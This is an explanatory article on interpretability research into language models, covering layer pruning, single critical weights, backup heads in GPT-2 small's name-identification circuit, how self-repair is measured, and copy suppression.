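Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks of consecutive layers from models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. To choose a block, they compared the stream entering it (*x*) with the stream leaving it (*y*):

*d* = (1/π) arccos(*x* · *y* / |*x*||*y*|)

The distance *d* is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 0.5 if they are at right angles. For example, if the stream enters as (10, 0) and the block adds (0, 1), *d* is about 0.03. The researchers deleted the block with the smallest average distance, which was usually in the deeper part of the network, and then briefly retrained the model to repair the join where the block had been.

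As layers were removed, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed nearly flat and then fell suddenly to the level of guessing. It fell after 45–55% of the layers were removed in the Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and about 20% in the Qwen models.

Other measures show earlier damage. Even after retraining, the models' loss on ordinary text rose steadily with each layer removed. In Llama-2-70B, accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HellaSwag (everyday common sense) fell with any amount of pruning. Gromov and colleagues tentatively suggest that the deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for stored knowledge.

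However, the order in which a model loses abilities may depend on how researchers shrink it. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023) tested pruning algorithms on six models and reported that recall of facts deteriorated before the ability to learn from examples in the prompt.

Retraining also affected which layers seemed expendable. Removing the deepest layers except the last worked badly without retraining, but after retraining it worked almost as well as choosing the block by distance. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) reports the same effect.

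### What later pruning studies found

Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that networks tolerate the removal of layers less well than early results indicated. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) removed one layer at a time from Qwen, Llama and Mistral models and tested them on mathematics, writing code and summarising. Removing some layers had little effect, such as a few early ones in Qwen and a few deeper ones in Llama. Removing certain others caused sharp drops in mathematics and code, and where these layers were depended on the model and the task. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) likewise reports that pruning layers harms test-time scaling, in which a model does better by computing for longer before it answers.

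Removing several layers together also does more damage. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) compared pruning methods on Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers. The table gives the perplexity on Wikipedia text for two existing methods. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Layers removed | SLEB | Shortened-LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.2 | 16.7 |
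| 6 | 19.5 | 36.4 |
| 9 | 27.5 | 82.0 |
| 12 | 58.1 | 304.5 |

The average loss is the logarithm of perplexity. With SLEB, increasing the number of removed layers from 3 to 6 and from 6 to 9 raised the loss by about 0.3 each time, but increasing it from 9 to 12 raised the loss by 0.75. The larger increase could come from removing layers that had been compensating for each other. However, pruning methods are designed to remove the least important layers first, so the last three may have mattered more on their own. In either case, the choice of layers had a large effect, since after 12 removals one method's perplexity was five times the other's.

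On current evidence, open-weight language models can lose a substantial share of their layers and still pass multiple-choice tests, but there is no general fraction that they can lose without harm. Outsiders can't run these experiments on models whose developers keep the weights private.

### A single weight can be indispensable

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that setting a single parameter to zero can destroy some language models' ability to produce text. Perplexity rose by three orders of magnitude, and accuracy on standard tests fell to the level of guessing. In Llama-7B, removing one such weight out of about 7 billion turns a sensible completion into gibberish.

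Random removal would almost never reveal this. Deleting a million random weights from a model of that size would remove a given weight about once in 7,000 attempts. Good average performance after random damage therefore doesn't limit how much harm a well-chosen removal can do.

A super weight can be important without containing the model's abilities. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) tried to train models by updating only 100 to 8,192 candidate weights, but this failed.

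Larger components can be critical too. Mixture-of-experts models contain many alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and run only a few of them for each token. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) identified a very small group of experts whose removal significantly worsens the output, especially in mathematical reasoning.

### Why a harmless removal is ambiguous

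A component that can be removed without visible harm may have been idle. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) gives an example in a simplified mathematical model of attention with a known number of hidden features for the heads to detect. With *H* heads and *F* features, the researchers could remove about *H* − *F* heads without much loss, leaving roughly one per feature. For example, about 6 of 8 heads were surplus when there were 2 features. After each removal, the researchers rescaled the remaining output to keep its overall strength constant, which ordinary ablation doesn't do.

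In a real network, nobody knows the number of features in advance, and an active component can look as expendable as an idle one. In the toy network from the first section, "Mary" still wins after A, the largest contributor, is removed, and changes in N and B make up for most of the loss. A test that recorded only the winner would find no change after removing either A or the idle component U.

D would look just as expendable if no other component compensated for its removal, because the others' votes would still be enough for "Mary" to win. Lad and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind for the robustness of the middle layers, in which many shallow paths through the network contribute to the prediction and no single path is essential. They also cite self-repair as supporting evidence, but independent voting doesn't require any component to change its output when another is missing.

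The pruning studies can't separate these explanations because they compare the network's performance before and after a removal, which reflects both what was lost and how the remaining components responded. Removing components in many different combinations helps expose backups, and Neuron Shapley, a method for dividing credit among units, averages over such combinations. To detect compensation, researchers have to measure the removed component's original output and how much the later components' outputs change after the removal.

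## What happened when the main heads of a known circuit were removed?

In GPT-2 small, three attention heads in the late layers contribute most to the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". When Wang and colleagues removed all three, that preference fell by only 5%. They had already traced how the model solves the task, so they could check which remaining heads had changed and what those heads normally did.

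### Twenty-six heads in seven roles

The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero. The example sentence is again "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Role | Heads | Works at | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | records that the preceding word was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | attends to the first "John" and writes its position |
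| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | attends to "went" and writes the position of the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | last word | steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | last word | attends to "Mary" and raises its score |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | last word | attends to a name and lowers its score |
| Backup name mover | eight heads in layers 9 to 11 (listed below) | last word | contributes more once the name movers are gone |

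Together these heads find the name that occurs twice and rule it out. The previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads supply the position of the first "John". S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") move this information from the second "John" to the last word, where it changes the name movers' queries, the vectors that determine where a head attends. The name movers then attend mainly to "Mary" and copy that name into the output.

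The S-inhibition heads pass on two signals, the position of the first "John" and the name itself. Wang and colleagues separated the two by replacing these heads' output with their output on altered sentences. Reversing the position signal moved the margin from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". Reversing the name signal lowered the margin only to 1.77, and reversing both lowered it to −3.16.

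If the model rules out whichever name is repeated, repeating both names should cause errors. The researchers tested this by inserting a sentence about the other person, such as "Mary had a good day", just before "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model assigned the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one in 23.4% of these passages, compared with 0.7% of ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%.

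The circuit includes only attention heads, but it depends on the MLP layers, which the researchers left running. Removing every MLP layer except the first lowered the margin to −1.1.

### Removing the three name movers

Wang and colleagues identified the name movers by path patching, a form of activation patching that measures a head's influence along chosen routes. They ran the model on an ordinary sentence but replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". They kept every other head at its original output, so the replacement could not affect later heads, and let the MLP layers recompute. Replacing head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the margin most, and replacing 10.7 or 11.10 raised it most.

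To remove a head, the researchers replaced its output with its average over many sentences with three different names. The task's ordinary sentences all repeat a name, and averaging over them would have preserved that useful clue. The researchers averaged separately within each sentence template because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another.

Most roles in the circuit belong to several heads, so the researchers removed all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any others. The margin fell by about 0.18. They then repeated the path patching on the damaged model. Heads that had raised the margin slightly before were now the main contributors. The two negative heads lowered the margin less than before, and head 10.7 now raised it. The loss was therefore small because some heads added more, like B in the toy network, and others subtracted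 less, like N.

### How eight heads became the backups

The number of backups depends on a cut-off. Wang and colleagues kept the heads that had no other role in the circuit and whose direct effect after the removal was above 2%, a choice they call arbitrary. They then looked at what these eight heads do in the intact model:

- 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 behave much like name movers.
- 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John", and copy both names.
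- 11.2 attends more to the first "John" and mainly raises the score of "John".
- 9.7 attends to the second "John". The main text describes it as copying that name, but the appendix describes its output as negative.

So only half of the backup heads resemble copies of the name movers. The researchers guessed that dropout during training caused the compensation, but they did not establish its cause or how it works.

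Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that finding the backups required removing groups of heads, guided by hypotheses about what the heads do. Without such hypotheses, a researcher would have 487,344 possible groups of three heads to try in GPT-2 small.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The backups do little in the intact model, so it isn't obvious that they belong in an explanation of how the model solves the task. Wang and colleagues proposed three tests. Let *F*(*X*) be the average margin when the heads in *X* run normally and averages replace all the others. *M* is the full model, *C* is the circuit, and *C* ∖ *K* is the circuit without the heads in *K*.

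**Faithfulness** asks whether the circuit does the task about as well as the model:

|*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| should be small.

The circuit's margin was 0.46 lower than the model's margin of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of it. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) argues that such a score is hard to interpret without a reference point and proposes comparing it with reference distributions.

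The faithfulness test also gives no reason to include the backups. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no backups or negative heads, had a margin that differed from the model's by only 0.1, so by this test alone it is the better explanation.

**Completeness** asks whether the circuit and the model still match after the same damage:

|*F*(*C* ∖ *K*) − *F*(*M* ∖ *K*)| should be small for every set *K* of heads in the circuit.

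In the toy network, a circuit of A, D and N has a margin of 4, the same as the full network's, because B writes 0. But if we remove A from both, the full network's margin is 3 and the circuit's is 2, because the circuit lacks B. The 13-head circuit failed in the same way. When the researchers removed whole classes of heads, the full model did much better than the small circuit because it still had heads that could compensate. To pass the test, the circuit had to include those backup heads.

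The researchers could not check every possible *K*, so they tested a sample. The 26-head circuit stayed close to the model when they removed random sets or whole classes. Its success on the name-mover class is weak evidence because the researchers had chosen the backup heads by how those heads responded to the same removal. A search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original margin, and the small circuit did about as badly. One of these sets combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. The researchers could not explain why such mixtures exposed a gap, so the circuit is incomplete in some way they did not identify.

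**Minimality** asks whether every head in the circuit is needed under some conditions:

|*F*(*C* ∖ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C* ∖ *K*)| should be large for at least one set *K*, for each head *v*.

In the toy network, B passes the test if *K* contains A, because removing B once A is gone lowers the margin from 3 to 2. The test therefore counts a backup as part of the circuit even if removing it from the intact network has no effect.

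The researchers removed the name movers from the circuit and then six of the real backups, one after another. Removing the three name movers lowered the margin by 0.51 points, and removing the six backups lowered it by a further 1.30. Among the backups, removing head 11.2, which favours "John" in the intact model, lowered the margin most, by 0.42. Head 9.0, which resembles a name mover, changed the margin by only 0.04 in a separate test. These amounts depend on which heads were already missing, so they can't be used to rank the heads. But they suggest that resemblance to a name mover is a poor guide to how much a head compensates. Vaidyanathan and colleagues likewise found that three of the four look-alikes gained almost no effect when the name movers were removed.

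The minimality figures start from a circuit margin of 2.62, although the faithfulness score implies 3.10, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

### Later experiments on GPT-2 small

The central result has held up, but the size of the loss varies. Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *MURANO*, found that the same three name movers and the same two negative heads were the strongest in each direction. When they replaced the three name movers' outputs with averages, the margin rose slightly, from 3.484 to 3.520. This is consistent with full compensation, but they did not measure how the other heads responded. They also confirmed only part of the account of S-inhibition. Altering the S-inhibition heads' influence on the name movers' queries lowered the margin through heads 9.9 and 10.0, as expected, but raised it slightly through head 9.6.

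*Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) ran a more direct test by removing the name movers and the backups both separately and together. On one sentence template, removing the name movers lowered the score by 0.463 points, removing the eight backups lowered it by 0.350, and removing both groups lowered it by 1.869, more than twice the sum of the separate drops. The excess over that sum averaged 1.08 points across four wordings and both orders of the names. It was 1.27 when the heads' outputs were replaced with zeros instead of averages, so the effect doesn't depend on one template or one method of removal. The drop from removing only the backups also shows that, as a group, they contribute to the intact model's score.

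However, backups account for only part of how the heads interact. Erramilli tried to predict the margin for 239 combinations of removed heads. A formula that treated the effects of the name movers, backups and negative heads as independent explained 75% of the variation. Adding an interaction between name movers and backups raised this to 77%, while adding one between name movers and negative heads raised it to 89%.

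Vaidyanathan and colleagues also provide new evidence on the circuit's faithfulness. When they replaced the outputs of the 118 heads outside the circuit with those heads' outputs on three-name sentences, the margin fell by 1.44. This drop is larger than the original gap of 0.46, perhaps because they used individual sentences instead of averages and replaced the outputs at every position. After they had replaced the circuit's own heads, replacing the other 118 raised the margin by 1.08. The heads outside the circuit therefore help the model while the circuit is working and push it toward the wrong name when the circuit is missing, a dependence that a list of the circuit's 26 heads doesn't capture.

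One circuit and one algorithm may not describe every sentence. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested the circuit on two kinds of prompt that the algorithm should be unable to solve. The circuit still worked, with a larger margin than the full model. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each sentence that the model completed correctly. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into groups by which name came first, and name mover 9.9 received markedly different input signals in the two orders. The original 5% is an average over both orders, so it could hide differences in how the model compensates.

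### The same task in other models

Larger models also solve the task, but they don't all use the same kinds of head. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) looked for heads with similar attention patterns in three models that use about 1 billion parameters per token, and removed the top five of each kind.

In Pythia 1B, removing the heads that resemble name movers raised accuracy by 7 percentage points from 90.4%. Removing the heads that resemble S-inhibition heads lowered it by 33 points, and removing both groups lowered it by 53 and reversed the margin from 4.00 to −0.47. If the separate effects on accuracy had added, the combined drop would have been 26 points. The two groups may compensate for each other, but accuracy isn't additive in the way the margin is, and Xu did not measure how the remaining heads changed. Any compensation was far from complete in OLMoE,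 a mixture-of-experts model, where removing the heads that resemble name movers lowered accuracy by 18 points, while removing random heads from the same layers had almost no effect on average.

These results need some caution because Xu reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name in only 57% of sentences, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 99.3%. The prompts or the scoring must differ substantially.

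Gemma-3-4B may have no small group of name movers to remove. *Test, then Route* (2026) swapped the roles of the two names and measured how much of the resulting change in the margin each head accounted for. The strongest head accounted for 27%, and three of the top ten showed no tendency to copy the names they attended to.

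## How is compensation by later components measured?

Researchers first remove a component in an ordinary ablation, which lets later components change in response. They then repeat the removal with the later components frozen at their outputs from the intact network. Compensation is the difference between the losses that the two removals cause.

### Removing a component with and without freezing

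A freezing experiment takes three runs on the same input. The first run leaves the network intact and saves every component's output. The second removes A and overwrites the output of each later component with its saved value, so A's own contribution is all that changes. The third removes A and lets the later components recompute. If *Y* is the margin, then:

direct effect = *Y*(A removed, later components frozen) − *Y*(intact)

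total effect = *Y*(A removed) − *Y*(intact)

compensation = total effect − direct effect

In the toy network, A writes 3, D writes 2, N writes −1 and B writes 0, for a margin of 4. Removing A while freezing N and B leaves 2 − 1 + 0 = 1, so the direct effect is −3. Removing A without freezing anything leaves 3, so the total effect is −1. The compensation is the total effect minus the direct effect, −1 − (−3) = 2, so N and B together restore 2 of the 3 points. Rushing and Nanda (2024) use the same subtraction for real attention heads in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, they count 0.3 as self-repair.

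Freezing only some of the later components shows where the compensation comes from:

| A removed, and frozen | D writes | N writes | B writes | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N and B | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| N | 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| nothing | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Freezing N raises the loss from 1 to 2, so N accounts for 1 of the 2 points of compensation. B accounts for the other.

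Gong and colleagues ran this experiment on the Mary-and-John circuit. Removing the three name movers raised the summed direct contribution of the eight backup heads from 0.57 to 1.68. Also freezing the backups at their outputs from the intact model lowered the margin by a further 0.57 points. Freezing eight random heads instead lowered it by 0.27 on average, but with an uncertainty of 0.37, so that control is imprecise.

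The further loss of 0.57 is only about half of the 1.11 points by which the backups' contribution had grown. The difference probably arose because freezing the backups changed the input to later components, which could then offset part of the loss. The toy network would show the same effect if it had a second backup, later than B, that wrote 1 only when both A and B wrote 0. Freezing B would then not lower the output, because the second backup would supply the missing point. The shares of compensation that researchers measure by freezing components one at a time therefore need not sum to the total.

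### Path patching

Freezing is a special case of path patching, which Wang and colleagues used to measure a head's influence along chosen routes. A has three routes to the margin: it writes to the margin directly, it causes N to write −1, and it keeps B at 0. If we leave A's output in the stream but remove it from N's input, N writes 0 and the margin rises to 5. Removing it from B's input instead also gives 5, because B then writes 1. Cutting the three routes separately changes the margin by −3, +1 and +1, which sum to the total effect of −1.

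Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, showed how to do this for any set of routes. Take a network with two layers, *f*₀ and *f*₁, that each add their output to the stream. Its output is

*x* + *f*₀(*x*) + *f*₁(*x* + *f*₀(*x*))

The input *x* appears four times, once for each path: straight to the output, through *f*₀ only, through *f*₁ only, and through both. If each appearance gets its own copy of the input, a researcher can feed a different input into one path without changing the other three. Each additional layer doubles the number of paths, so in practice researchers test groups of paths.

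Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ordinary patching can't distinguish a component that influences another directly from one that does so only through a third. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching, which can separate these routes, to check the textbook account of induction heads in a two-layer transformer. In that account, the induction heads use the output of a previous-token head and otherwise read the tokens directly. These paths explained only 28% of the induction heads' effect on the model's loss. Adding paths that the account leaves out, through first-layer heads that attend to the same token or the one just before it, raised the figure to 49%.

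The measured direct effect depends on which components the researchers freeze. Because Wang and colleagues let the MLP layers recompute, their direct effects include any influence that passes through an MLP layer. If N were part of an MLP layer and B were a head, they would measure a direct effect of −2 for A instead of −3. That direct effect would include N's point of compensation, so the measured compensation would be 1.

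### What to do about normalisation

In a real transformer, freezing every head and MLP layer doesn't freeze the normalisation factor *σ*, which depends on the whole stream. Rushing and Nanda derive what happens to a logit if a component is removed and only *σ* can respond:

change in logit = (*σ*/*σ*′ − 1) × logit + (*σ*/*σ*′) × direct effect

Here *σ*′ is the new factor, and the direct effect uses the old one. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the removed head contributed 0.5, and the removal shrinks the stream so that *σ*/*σ*′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. By the subtraction above, the difference of 0.29 is self-repair, although no later head or MLP layer has changed its output. A margin is less sensitive to the rescaling. With a margin of 4, the first term would be only 0.08.

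Researchers can treat this rescaling as part of the compensation or as part of the direct effect. Rushing and Nanda calculate direct effects with the original *σ*, so they count the rescaling as self-repair and then report it separately. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) instead swaps a component's output in the final stream just before normalisation, so the model recomputes *σ* and the rescaling becomes part of the direct effect. A third option is to hold *σ* at its intact value in every run. Gong and colleagues did this and found that the backup heads kept about 80% of the importance they gained when the name movers were removed, so most of that gain did not come from rescaling.

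Measured compensation also depends on the output scale. If we measure the toy network by the probability of "Mary" instead of the margin, removing A lowers it by 25.1 percentage points with N and B frozen and by 2.9 without freezing. Compensation is then 88% of the direct loss, compared with 67% on the margin. The separate contributions of N and B also no longer add up to the total. Freezing either one alone adds 7.2 points to the drop, but freezing both adds 22.2. The extra 7.8 points are an interaction, produced by the curve that turns margins into probabilities. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a general version of this. A total effect splits into a direct part, an indirect part and an interaction, and the interaction is zero if the output is a sum of separate contributions. Logits with a fixed *σ* meet that condition for the components' final outputs, which is a good reason to measure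 compensation in logits.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues measured compensation at every layer of a language model and named it the Hydra effect, after the mythical Greek monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. They used a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball".

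For each prompt, the researchers removed one attention layer (all its heads together) or one MLP layer at a time, at the last position only. To remove a layer, they replaced its output with its output on each of 15 other prompts in turn and averaged the results. Individual replacements varied a lot, but on average they reduced the removed layer's contribution to about zero.

They compared two measures of a layer's importance, both based on the token that the intact model ranked highest. The unembedding-based measure is the layer's direct logit attribution for that token, relative to the vocabulary average. The ablation-based measure is the change in the token's logit when the layer is removed. The ablation-based measure was usually smaller. The two were also poorly correlated except in the late layers, so ranking layers by one would poorly predict their ranking by the other.

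#### The network as a causal graph

To explain the mismatch, McGrath and colleagues described the network as a causal graph. The prompt is the external input, each layer's output is a variable, and a known function computes each variable from earlier ones. Ablating a layer cuts the arrows that lead into it and sets its output to a chosen value. The unembedding-based measure approximates the layer's direct effect, and the ablation-based measure is its total effect. Only layers at the last position can affect the next token directly. Anything computed at an earlier position has to pass through an attention head first.

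The definitions come from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001). It defines the natural direct effect of a treatment as its effect when every intermediate variable stays at the value it would have had without the treatment. This is hard to measure in medicine because it requires knowing how the same patient would have fared both with and without the treatment. But a network can process the same prompt repeatedly, with any variable set to any value.

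Two equations illustrate how a total effect can vanish. Let *u* be the input, *x* a component that normally equals *u*, and *y* = *x* + *f* the output.

- **Erasure:** *f* = −*x*. The later component cancels whatever *x* writes, so *y* is always 0.
- **Self-repair:** *f* = 0 if *x* = *u*, and *f* = *u* otherwise. If we set *x* to 0, the later component supplies *u* instead.

In both cases, removing *x* leaves *y* unchanged. N is a partial form of the first case because it cancels a third of A's output, and B is a partial form of the second.

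#### Which layers changed

The researchers located the compensation by comparing each later layer's direct contribution before and after removing a layer. When they removed attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed substantially more to the top token's logit, while the contributions of the other later attention layers hardly changed. Many late MLP layers had been lowering that logit, and they lowered it less after the removal.

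They then added up these changes for every layer and every prompt:

compensation = Σ (direct contribution after removal − direct contribution before), summed over all later layers

In the toy network, N changes by 0 − (−1) = 1 and B changes by 1 − 0 = 1, which gives the same total of 2 as the subtraction method.

Removing an early layer had a large total effect but almost no direct effect, since later layers relied on its output. Removing one of the last layers had only a direct effect, because few layers remained to compensate. Compensation was strongest in the middle of the network, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing a middle layer that contributed 2 points would lower the logit by only about 0.6. Past layer 13, the fitted slope of compensation against direct effect was below 1 at every layer, so restoration was partial on average.

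The removed layer's direct effect correlated most strongly with the later layers' response at attention layer 23, where the two shared 92% of their variance. Almost all of that response came from MLP layers that suppressed the top token less than before. When the researchers removed earlier layers, increased contributions from other attention layers made up more of the response. The image of a Hydra growing new heads therefore describes only part of the compensation, and it is least accurate for layer 23.

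#### Dropout is not required

The model's developers trained it without dropout or any method that randomly skips whole layers. Wang and colleagues had guessed that dropout caused the backup behaviour in GPT-2 small. McGrath and colleagues say they disproved this, but they showed only that compensation can arise without dropout. Dropout may still have strengthened it in GPT-2 small.

McGrath and colleagues also tested only one model and one kind of prompt, and they removed whole layers, which disturbs a network more than removing a single head. Rushing and Nanda later found self-repair on ordinary text after removing single heads. McGrath and colleagues also measured only contributions to one token's logit. Attention layer 20 may have restored the score of "baseball" but not other information that layer 18 would have passed on, and they note that their experiments can't show whether this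 happened.

### A gap can have other causes

A total effect smaller than the direct effect shows that something after the removed component offset part of the loss. It doesn't show that anything detected the loss or replaced what was missing. Pearl discusses a birth-control pill suspected of causing blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancies, which cause clots too, so its total effect on clots is smaller than its direct effect. If a woman stops taking the pill, her risk from the pill falls and her risk from pregnancy rises. The arithmetic is the same as for A and N, even though pregnancy doesn't repair anything here.

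Indirect effects can also make the total effect larger than the direct one. In the first section's example of joint necessity, E writes a signal that F needs in order to add 2 points. Removing E has a direct effect of 0, because E adds nothing to the margin itself, and a total effect of −2, because F can no longer add its 2 points. The formula gives a compensation of −2. Rushing and Nanda call such a case downstream breakage when the removed component had been helping the right answer.

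Compensation and breakage can cancel out. Suppose that F also depends on A and stops writing its 2 points when A is removed. N and B together still restore 2 points, so the total effect of removing A is −3, the same as its direct effect. A researcher who compared only those two numbers would conclude that nothing had compensated. Unlike simple subtraction, McGrath and colleagues' method measures each later component separately, so it would reveal all three changes.

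Near-cancellation occurs in real models. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) studied a fast, derivative-based approximation to activation patching and examined important components it had missed. Two of the worst misses had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects. (A's ratio in the toy network is 3.) But among components with any direct effect, the median ratio was 0.77, so the total effect was larger for more than half of them. Large gaps in the direction of compensation are therefore not typical of every kind of component. The approximation improved when the researchers blocked the derivative through one layer at a time, which is equivalent to freezing that layer.

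Compensation can also be measured without splitting the output into contributions. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) altered layers in networks that make predictions from tables of data, and compared the drop in performance immediately after the altered layer with the drop at the final output. In a model called TabPFN 2.5, some changes to later layers caused a large immediate drop but almost no final drop, while damage from changes to early layers usually persisted. The comparison shows that the layers after an altered one can recover the prediction, but not which components do so or how.

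Finally, as Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, researchers can't distinguish a component like N from one like B with a single removal. Each accounts for 1 point when A is gone. If we only halve A's output, to 1.5, N's output shrinks in proportion, from −1 to −0.5, but B still writes 0 because some of A's output remains. Researchers have to vary the removed signal by degrees to tell a constant proportional response from a switch. Ahmad and colleagues add that reading contributions through the final projection becomes less reliable further from the output, which they think explains why earlier studies found compensating components only in late layers.

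## How can a head that opposes the answer cause self-repair?

In GPT-2 small, the real component most like N is head 10.7, one of the two negative name movers. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) identified which words the head opposes and found that it follows the same rule on ordinary text.

### The rule in three steps

Their main example is "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war". Without head 10.7, as McDougall, Conmy and Rushing note in *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a blog post about the work, the model predicts "love" again. In the intact model:

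1. Earlier components raise the score of "love" as the next word, copying it from the text.
2. At the word "and", head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love", because "love" is what the model is predicting at that point.
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the score of "love", which leaves "war" ahead.

In copy suppression, a head lowers a word's score only if earlier layers predict the word and it appears earlier in the text.

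In the Mary-and-John sentence, the copied word is "Mary", so the same rule makes the head work against the right answer. The rule also applies beyond names. On repeated sequences of random tokens, where copying correctly predicts the next token, head 10.7 opposed copying more than any other head in the model.

### Which weights do each step

An attention head has one set of weights for choosing where to attend and another for choosing what to write. The query-key (QK) circuit compares the stream at the current position, *q*, with the stream at an earlier position, *k*:

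attention score = *q*ᵀ *W*_QK *k*

The head attends most to the positions with the highest scores. The output-value (OV) circuit then turns the vector *k* at each position into *W*_OV *k*, which the head adds to the stream in proportion to its attention there. These matrices are fixed after training, so McDougall and colleagues could test them on every token in the vocabulary.

To test step 3, they passed each token's vector through the OV circuit and then through the unembedding matrix, which gives the change in every logit when the head attends to that token. They took the vectors from the output of the first MLP layer because GPT-2 small relies on these more than on the original token vectors. For 84.7% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the".

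For step 2, they used a token's unembedding vector as the query, as though the stream contained only a prediction of that token, and scored it against every token as a key. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the highest-scoring key was the same token. However, GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, so the head might have been attending to earlier copies of the current word. When they used the current word's vector as the query, the match was much weaker, which counts against that explanation.

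### How much of the head's effect the rule explains

The weights show what the head would do with clean, artificial input. To test it on real text, the researchers took a large collection of web pages and sampled from the 5% of predictions for which the head mattered most. In 80% of the sample, a word from earlier in the text met three conditions: it was among the model's ten most likely predictions before the head ran, it was one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and it was among the ten tokens whose scores the head lowered most. For instance, after "easy-to-guess Adobe" in a sentence about Adobe users, the head lowers the score of a third "Adobe", which makes "passwords" more likely.

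They then deleted everything the head writes directly to the output except copy suppression. The head could use information only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and could only lower the score of the token it had attended to. They measured how far this changed the model's predictions, using KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical:

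share explained = 1 − (divergence with only copy suppression kept) / (divergence with the head's direct effect removed)

The result was 76.9%. Among the 1% of predictions that depended most on the head, it was 88.1%.

A score well above zero doesn't by itself identify a copy suppressor, because the same two restrictions also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers. The result also depends on the measure. Copy suppression accounts for 82% of the head's average benefit to the model's loss, but only 45% of its effect when helpful and harmful changes are not allowed to cancel.

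The weakest part of the account is its explanation of where the head attends. When McDougall and colleagues recomputed the head's attention using only the predicted token's direction in the stream, they recovered 25% of the effect. Allowing for related words, such as "prison" and "prisons", and fitting an adjustment for each token raised this to 61%. The head therefore also responds to something else in the stream, which they could not identify.

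### Why removing the name movers looks like repair

Suppose that head 10.7 would lower the margin by 2 points if it gave all its attention to "Mary", but it gives only half, so it lowers the margin by 1. If we remove the heads that predicted "Mary" and head 10.7's attention to "Mary" falls to zero, it no longer lowers the margin, and the output recovers 1 point of the margin lost through the removal. N does the same when we remove A. This doesn't require a mechanism that detects the damage, because the head has less of a prediction to suppress. Ahmad and colleagues describe this kind of opposition as a standing feature of the intact model.

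The toy network simplifies by having N always write minus one third of A's output. A real head's response depends on its attention, and a softmax divides a fixed total of attention among the earlier tokens, so halving the prediction does not necessarily halve the suppression.

McDougall and colleagues checked that the name movers control the two negative heads by replacing the signal these heads receive from the name movers with the signal from sentences containing three different names. The negative heads then attended almost equally to "Mary" and the first "John". Average attention to "Mary" exceeded attention to "John" by only 0.08 in head 10.7 and 0.0006 in head 11.10. With attention split this evenly, the heads would lower both names by about the same amount and leave the margin between them nearly unchanged.

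To measure how much of the self-repair comes from each later head, they compared each head's direct contribution before and after the removal, as McGrath and colleagues had done for whole layers. They then divided each head's change by the sum of the changes. N's share is 50% in the toy network. In GPT-2 small, the two negative heads together account for 39%.

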